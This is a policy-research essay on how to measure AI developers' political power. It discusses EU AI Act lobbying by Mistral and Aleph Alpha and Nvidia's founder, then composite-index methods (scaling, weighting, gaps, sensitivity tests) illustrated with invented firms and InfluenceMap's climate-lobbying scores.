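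Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that lobbying by two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, was decisive in the push for lighter AI rules. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months after its founding, its representatives met the head of the Commission department responsible for digital policy. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs and had influence with President Macron. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November, and its founder attended a full cabinet retreat. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate uses of AI but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that position. France, Germany and Italy then pressed together for lighter rules.

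This case appears strong because the companies made a clear request, had access to the people who decided, and got an outcome close to what they wanted. Mistral's chief executive called the final text "perfectly manageable for us". Neither company's market share could explain such access.

Mistral's influence is hard to isolate because much larger companies wanted the same thing. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft met senior European politicians that year, and that 78 per cent of high-level Commission meetings on AI were with business. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that, according to many people involved, the American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. If the deal was already under discussion during the negotiations,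 as Bertuzzi suspected, some of Mistral's influence may have been Microsoft's. Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to look into it.

The computing threshold does separate the small firms from the large ones. By the campaigners' account, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above it when the Act was agreed. OpenAI, the market leader, would not have chosen a rule that burdened it and spared Mistral, so the threshold is better evidence of the start-ups' influence than the deletion of obligations that everybody disliked. But officials may have set it simply because they thought the largest models were the most dangerous. Whether Mistral gained also depends on the starting point, because it ended up with more obligations than under the Commission's original proposal of 2021, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models.

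Corporate Europe Observatory's account relies more on the companies' access than on officials' reasons. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably made the French and German positions firmer, but nobody seems to have shown how much of the final text depended on the two companies.

### National pride

Both companies told politicians that strict rules would make a "sovereign" European AI industry impossible. That argument appealed to governments that feared falling behind the United States and China. A foreign company of the same size could not have used it, so national pride might explain the part of the two companies' influence that their size doesn't.

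The German evidence gives this some support. In April 2023, before the run of meetings with Aleph Alpha, an internal memo at the economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because AI was getting so much press coverage. Ministers apparently wanted to be seen with a German AI company. Aleph Alpha may have needed little effort to win them over, which would make its influence closer to structural power, but based on prestige instead of jobs and investment.

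Researchers could test whether national pride gives developers influence by comparing how a government treats domestic and foreign developers of similar size that make similar requests. If it does, Mistral should have more influence in Paris than in Madrid. That difference would not be proof, because Mistral also has better personal connections in Paris, and the career of Cédric O, a former minister, could explain its access. A French start-up without a former minister on its side would be a useful comparison, and so would a well-connected foreign one.

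Being a domestic company isn't enough in itself. Anthropic is as American as OpenAI, and the Pentagon excluded it anyway.

### Nvidia and its founder

Nvidia is the opposite case, with enormous sales and a small lobbying budget. The equal-size method would make it look like one of the least political large companies in America, which few people who follow export controls would believe. Officials may listen to Nvidia because other companies need its chips, or because its founder, Jensen Huang, has unusual standing with them.

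Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 briefly offered a chance to tell these explanations apart. *Jensen out* (Fried, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that he had resigned as chief executive and left the board, after 33 years of becoming synonymous with the company. According to Hindustan Times' *Marco Rubio's memo presented CIA report on Jensen Huang in stronger terms* (2026), he left after a memo by the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, about a CIA report on him. Nvidia later announced that its board had reinstated him.

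If the press account is right, one of the largest firms in the world lost its chief executive for a time after an official's memo, which counts against the idea that size protects a company from the state. The Hindustan Times also suggested that the affair could strengthen efforts in Congress to restrict Nvidia's sales to China.

When a founder leaves, the company keeps its products, customers and revenue but loses one person's connections, much as lobbyists lose a connection when the senator they once worked for leaves office. If officials then become less receptive to the company's requests, the founder's standing was probably part of its political power. A researcher would compare meetings, licence decisions and the wording of draft export rules before and after the departure, and do the same for a similar company whose leader stayed.

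Huang's case is a poor test because he returned within weeks, while licences and bills take months. His departure also arose from a dispute with officials, so any worse treatment might reflect the dispute and not the loss of his connections. Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 had no such political cause, but it lasted only five days. A retirement with a date set long in advance would be far more informative than either case.

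## Combining the measures into an index or a profile

Legislators and editors who want to know which developer is most powerful usually want one number. A composite index produces one by scaling, weighting and adding several indicators. The number is easy to quote, but the index builder's choices can decide which company comes first.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

The most detailed plan for measuring power in AI this way is the AI Power Disparity Index, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025. They treat power as a relation between two actors, so a company has power over a particular ministry or university rather than power in general. Following a textbook by Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner, they say that A influences B when A's wants affect what B does, or is inclined to do, in the direction A prefers. This definition covers officials who give way before anyone asks. But the index covers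 only power that somebody exercises and leaves out the advantages that social systems give to some actors, so it could miss much structural power.

For each pair of actors they would fill in a vector, an ordered list with six entries:

(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

The first four entries in the list are Dahl's dimensions of power. The domain needs no entry because it follows from how many actors A has power over. Each pair of actors needs two lists, one for A's power over B and one for B's power over A. Kim and colleagues begin with four groups.

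| Group | Whom it covers | Example of its power over another group |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | Scholars in computer science, politics, ethics and other fields | Trains the researchers whom companies hire |
| Civil society | The public, communities and campaign groups | Audits AI systems and takes their makers to court |
| Technology sector | Large corporations and start-ups | Funds university research and gives universities access to models |
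| Government | National and local officials | Buys AI systems and passes laws about them |

An index of four groups has 12 ordered pairs and 72 entries. Kim and colleagues suggest that the index could split the technology sector into ten companies, which would make 13 actors, 156 pairs and 936 entries, most of which have no published data. Without the split, the index could not compare developers, and it would average companies that want opposite things, such as Meta and Anthropic on open models.

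Kim and colleagues conclude that the largest disparities are between the technology sector and the other groups, and that the sector is gaining power. They cite falling hardware costs, rising private investment and the spread of capable models. These changes in resources don't establish that any government decided differently. Cheaper hardware and widely available models may also help universities and campaign groups.

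To choose the indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, a series of anonymous surveys in which experts see a summary of everyone's answers after each round and can revise their own. The first round would invite comments on the whole idea. Later rounds would settle which groups and indicators to include, where to find data, how to handle gaps in it and who should publish updates, continuing until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because campaigners might defer to company experts or professors in an open meeting.

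Kim and colleagues have completed only the theoretical framework, which is the first of ten steps in the standard manual, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008). They have not chosen indicators, collected data or set weights, and no edition with scores seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Related projects have advanced parts of the plan. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) used separate questionnaires for decision makers in academia, civil society, business and government, the same four groups as in the plan. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI itself as an actor beside the state, enterprises and the people, and maps five kinds of power between them, but gives no scores. The AI Pluralism Index, which *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) applied to AI producers in a pilot, is the closest to a working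 index. It scores how far the people affected by AI can shape it, so it measures a company's openness to influence, not its influence over governments.

### Choosing indicators and handling gaps

The effects of the OECD's steps are easiest to follow with three invented firms, each scored from 0 to 100 on four dimensions.

| Firm | Money | Policy results | Attention | Government dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
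| A | 90 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 10 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The OECD warns index builders against mixing inputs with outputs. An index of innovation performance, for example, should not add research spending to the number of new products. The table above mixes the two, because money is an input and policy results are outputs. An index that adds the two columns will rank a firm higher for spending more to win the same clause.

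The OECD also recommends dividing indicators by a measure of size to make small and large countries comparable. AI developers' lobbying doesn't grow in proportion to their revenue, so it is safer to leave their scores undivided and list each firm's size beside them.

Missing data are a bigger problem for political power than for most subjects. Methods for filling gaps generally assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Developers break this assumption when they route their largest payments through channels with no disclosure, and no statistical test can detect the pattern.

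Suppose a researcher cannot find firm C's money score, which is actually 10. With that score, C averages 42.5 and comes second to B, which averages 45. Filling the gap with the average of A's and B's money scores, 67.5, raises C's average to 56.9, and leaving money out for C raises it to 53.3. Both methods wrongly put C first. A better method is to calculate C's average using the lowest and highest possible money scores. This gives a range of 40 to 65, so the researcher should report that either B or C could be first.

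### Scaling

Dollars, hours of attention and months needed to switch suppliers have no common unit, so anyone building an index has to convert them to the same scale. Ranking the firms on each measure is simple but discards the size of the gaps between them. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent about $700,000 more on federal lobbying than Alphabet, and Nvidia spent $50,000 more than OpenAI, but a ranking would count each gap as one place.

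Min–max scaling gives the lowest firm 0 and the highest 100, and places the rest proportionally between them. In that quarter, OpenAI would score 0 with $1.2 million, Meta 100 with $6 million and Anthropic 16 with $1.97 million. If the researcher then added a developer that reported no lobbying, Anthropic's score would rise to 33 and OpenAI's to 20, although neither had spent more.

*Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), an index of AI development in the United States and Chinese regions, fixes the ends of each scale in advance. On a lobbying scale where 0 means no spending and 100 means $10 million a quarter, Anthropic would score about 20 whichever other developers were included. Fixed ends also let readers compare scores from year to year.

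### Weighting and adding

Equal weights rank the three firms B, C, A. Two other reasonable methods give different orders.

| Firm | Equal weights | Geometric mean | Half the weight on money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0 | 32.2 | 56.7 |
| B | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| C | 42.5 | 31.3 | 31.7 |
| Order | B, C, A | B, A, C | A, B, C |

With equal weights, a high score in one dimension makes up for low scores elsewhere, point for point. A's 90 for money isn't enough to offset its three low scores. Giving money half the weight leaves a sixth for each of the others, so a point for money counts three times as much as a point in any other dimension. A then gains nearly 17 points, and C, which spends little, loses almost 11.

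The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. For A it is (90 × 20 × 20 × 30)^¼ = 32.2. The geometric mean equals the ordinary average when all the scores are the same, as B's are, and falls further below it the more unequal they are. C's geometric mean is more than 11 points below its average because of its 10 for money, while A's is about 8 points below, so A overtakes C. Raising a firm's lowest score by a given number of points increases its geometric mean the most. Ten more points for money would raise C from 31.3 to 37.2, but ten more for policy results would raise it only to 32.2.

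The geometric mean fits the theory that power requires strength in every dimension, but that theory is doubtful here. If a government depends completely on a developer, the developer may not need to lobby, yet a zero for money would make its whole score zero.

An index builder can also unintentionally give money half the weight. Suppose an index has six equally weighted indicators: lobbying expenditure, number of lobbyists, election spending, and one each for policy results, attention and dependence. The first three concern money, and if A scores 90 on each of them, the index ranks A first, then B, then C. The OECD warns that weighting indicators equally can hide the fact that some dimensions count more than others.

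The weights in a weighted average are rates of exchange between measures, though people tend to read them as statements of importance. If one point for money stands for $100,000 of lobbying, the third method treats $100,000 as worth three points of policy results. That rate would be hard to defend to a company that the index ranks badly, or to a court. The US Federal Communications Commission's Diversity Index failed in court partly because of its weights.

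### Testing the ranking

A sensitivity test repeats the calculation under other reasonable choices and shows how often the result changes. Suppose a researcher varies the weight on money and divides the remaining weight equally among the other dimensions. Firm C ranks first if money gets less than about 19 per cent of the weight, B between 19 and 32.5 per cent, and A above that.

The researcher can also vary all four weights at once. If every combination that adds up to 100 per cent is equally likely, C leads in 42 per cent of combinations, A in 30 per cent and B, which leads under equal weights, in 28 per cent.

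Another method the OECD describes ignores the size of the scores and counts only who is ahead in each dimension. B beats A in three of four dimensions, and C ties with both, two to two. The method therefore shows only that B ranks above A, but a very high score in one dimension can't hide low scores in the rest.

Some indices give similar results when their weights change. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of laws on misinformation, weights governments' powers from 1 for requiring a correction to 5 for imprisonment. Equal weights gave the same regional pattern, with the highest averages in the Asia-Pacific and African groups. The study still recommends against reading its index as a precise ranking. Averages over dozens of countries are also likely to change less with the weights than a ranking of six or eight companies.

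### A score, a profile or a threshold

The OECD describes a long dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single number. Supporters want one because it attracts the press and policymakers, while opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they consider any weights arbitrary. Kim and colleagues favour an index partly because the Human Development Index and the HHI have influenced policy. But the HHI is a poor precedent because it adds up squared market shares within a single market, so it doesn't need to weight different kinds of measures against each other.

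A profile reports each dimension separately. For the invented firms, it would show that A spends heavily but achieves little, that C gets results and has a large audience, and that B is moderate on every dimension. It can also help in choosing remedies, since spending limits would affect A far more than C. But readers may average the columns anyway, or quote only the one that supports their argument.

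A regulator can apply thresholds to a profile to decide which developers to review. A rule that covered any developer scoring 75 or more in at least one dimension would catch A for its money and C for its policy results, but not B, which has the highest score under equal weights. A rule that required at least 40 in every dimension would catch only B. The regulator therefore has to decide whether it is worried about extreme power of one kind or moderate power of every kind, and a single score hides that choice.

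A firm can avoid crossing a threshold by staying just below it. This does little damage if crossing only triggers a review, as the EU's 45-million-user threshold triggers a duty to assess risks. It would do much more if crossing brought a fine or a break-up, because firms would then have more reason to hide their power.

For most purposes, the best choice is a profile with a review threshold for each dimension. A single score is legitimately useful only for attracting attention, but the ranking it produces may change when somebody adjusts a weight.

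### A working precedent in climate lobbying

InfluenceMap, a non-profit think tank, has scored companies' lobbying on climate policy since 2015. By September 2024 it covered about 600 companies and 300 industry associations, according to its *LobbyMap Methodology*. Its staff collect public evidence such as consultation comments, executives' statements, company websites, financial filings and documents obtained under freedom-of-information laws. They score each item from −2 (opposes the policy) to +2 (strongly supports it). A company gets −1 if it says it supports a policy but attaches conditions that would seriously weaken that policy.

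The scorers compare each item with an outside benchmark instead of their own opinion. For general questions, the benchmark comes from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. For a specific law, it is the government's proposal, but only if that proposal still reflects the original intent and lobbying has not already changed it much. Researchers who measure preference attainment could use the same rule to choose a starting point.

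InfluenceMap reports several results for each company:

- The Organisation Score, from 0 to 100, measures how far the company's own lobbying supports climate policy in line with the science.
- The Relationship Score does the same for the industry associations it belongs to, and gives more weight to close ties such as a seat on the board.
- The Performance Band, from A+ to F, combines those two scores.
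- Engagement Intensity, from 0 to 100, measures how active the company is, whichever side it takes. A score above 25 indicates highly active or strategic lobbying.

Measuring intensity separately from position stops a quiet supporter from looking like a leading campaigner. InfluenceMap's *Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Leaders, 2023* (2023) required companies to meet separate criteria for their own position, their intensity and their indirect influence, and 27 did. This works like a threshold on every dimension, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a weak result on another.

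By contrast, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Policy Engagement* includes companies' political influence in a broader climate score, where three indicators carry 1, 2 and 2 per cent of the performance assessment. A company that scored zero on all three would lose five points out of a hundred.

InfluenceMap's checks mostly make its scores traceable. Public profiles link to the evidence and quote the passage that staff scored. Companies can comment on their scores at any time, and InfluenceMap has more than 500 contacts a year with companies and associations about its analysis. InfluenceMap's *Comments and Questions* also invites anyone to comment on the benchmarks. An advisory group of investors, researchers and campaigners guides the work.

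These checks can catch a misread document, but they don't establish that two scorers would give the same marks. The system aims for results that anyone could replicate, yet its methodology reports no figure for agreement between scorers. Mushkani tests this agreement for the AI Pluralism Index, as well as how the index's results change under other assumptions and how they correlate with other indices.

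InfluenceMap's scores also do not measure power, only what companies ask for and how hard they push for it. InfluenceMap leaves the effect of a single company on a particular decision to further research. When InfluenceMap (2021) ranked the most influential companies and associations, it combined their positions and intensity with their "absolute economic and political clout". This makes company size part of the result, which defeats the purpose of an index meant to separate political power from market power.

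AI policy has no equivalent of the IPCC to provide a benchmark. Experts disagree about whether stricter limits on open models would make the world safer, so a scale from "obstructive" to "supportive" would mostly reflect the scorers' own politics. A version for AI developers could record positions on specific questions, such as outside audits, open models and the overriding of state laws, without scoring any position as better. Engagement Intensity needs fewer changes because it doesn't depend on which side a company takes.

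### Objections and replies

Baldwin argues that nobody can add up an actor's power over different targets, and Kim and colleagues accept that seeking a single figure for a technology company's total power would be futile. Gross domestic product can add haircuts to cars because both have market prices, but no such price exists for comparing influence over a Senate committee with influence over a French ministry. Kim and colleagues leave open the possibility of combining the vectors into an overall picture of each actor, which is harmless if the entries stay separate. Although the objection rules out a grand total, developers can still be compared on one kind of decision by one body.

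Developers will also adapt to whatever the index counts. Suppose firm A moves half of its political spending from registered lobbyists to unregistered advisers, and its money score falls from 90 to 45. Its average drops from 40 to 28.75 although its influence is the same, and the public now knows less about it. An index can limit this problem by measuring the same activity from several sources, such as filings, officials' calendars and the records of trade associations. Keeping the indicators secret would be a worse solution, since nobody could check the result. InfluenceMap's Relationship Score also helps, because a company can't improve its band much by leaving unpopular lobbying to its trade association. Indicators of effects are harder to manipulate than indicators of spending, so an index should not rely mainly on spending.

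Another complaint is that the index would penalize disclosure, because a firm that discloses everything gives researchers more to count. InfluenceMap (2024) partly addresses this by comparing what a company discloses about its lobbying with its own independent findings, and grading the accuracy of the disclosure separately. An AI index could do the same and print a range for each score. An open firm might score 45 to 50 for money and a secretive one 20 to 80. If the regulator applied its review threshold to the top of the range, the secretive firm could avoid a review only by disclosing more. This would be unfair where a law forbids disclosure, as with classified contracts, so the index should mark those gaps separately.

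The hardest objection to answer is that whoever picks the experts shapes the result. Kim and colleagues plan to recruit partly through their own contacts and those contacts' contacts. They recognize that this could favour people who think as they do, and plan to add experts from underrepresented groups. Balance is hard to achieve in practice. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round survey on European AI governance, had 29 experts, with two from private business in the first round and one in the second. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts, which suggests that a large panel is feasible, though a large panel isn't necessarily balanced.

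Even a balanced panel could mislead readers if the organizers published only its average. Suppose company experts would give money 15 per cent of the weight and campaigners would give it 40 per cent, with the rest divided equally among the other measures. Firm C would rank first under the company experts' weights and firm A under the campaigners'. The average weight of 27.5 per cent would put firm B first, which neither group supports. The organizers should therefore publish the ranking under each group's weights. They could also follow Saeri and colleagues, who named most of their participants but kept individual answers anonymous, published the data and disclosed that the bank funding the study had reviewed its design.

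### A procedure for a first edition

A small first edition will be easier to defend. It could cover six to eight developers and one government, such as the US federal government during the Congress that begins in January 2027.

1. State which decisions the index covers, and record each developer's position on them before the bargaining starts.
2. Choose one or two indicators for each dimension, and label each as a resource, an act or an effect.
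3. Fix the ends of every scale, the starting points for policy results and the review thresholds, and publish them before collecting data.
4. Have two people score each document separately, without the company's name where possible, and publish how often they agree.
5. Report gaps as ranges. Do not fill them with averages.
6. Print each developer's revenue and market share beside its profile, and test whether the scores add anything to a prediction based on size.
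7. Send the draft to the developers and to their critics, correct factual errors, and publish the comments that did not lead to changes.
8. Publish the profile without a total. If the sponsor insists on a total, publish with it the share of possible weightings under which each developer comes first.
9. Release the data, and repeat the exercise a year later. When an indicator changes, publish the old and new versions together for one edition.

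Most of the work would be in the first, fourth and seventh steps, which require people who can read bills closely and developers willing to answer questions. The calculations are easier because the Joint Research Centre offers the COIN Tool, which implements many of the handbook's recommendations.
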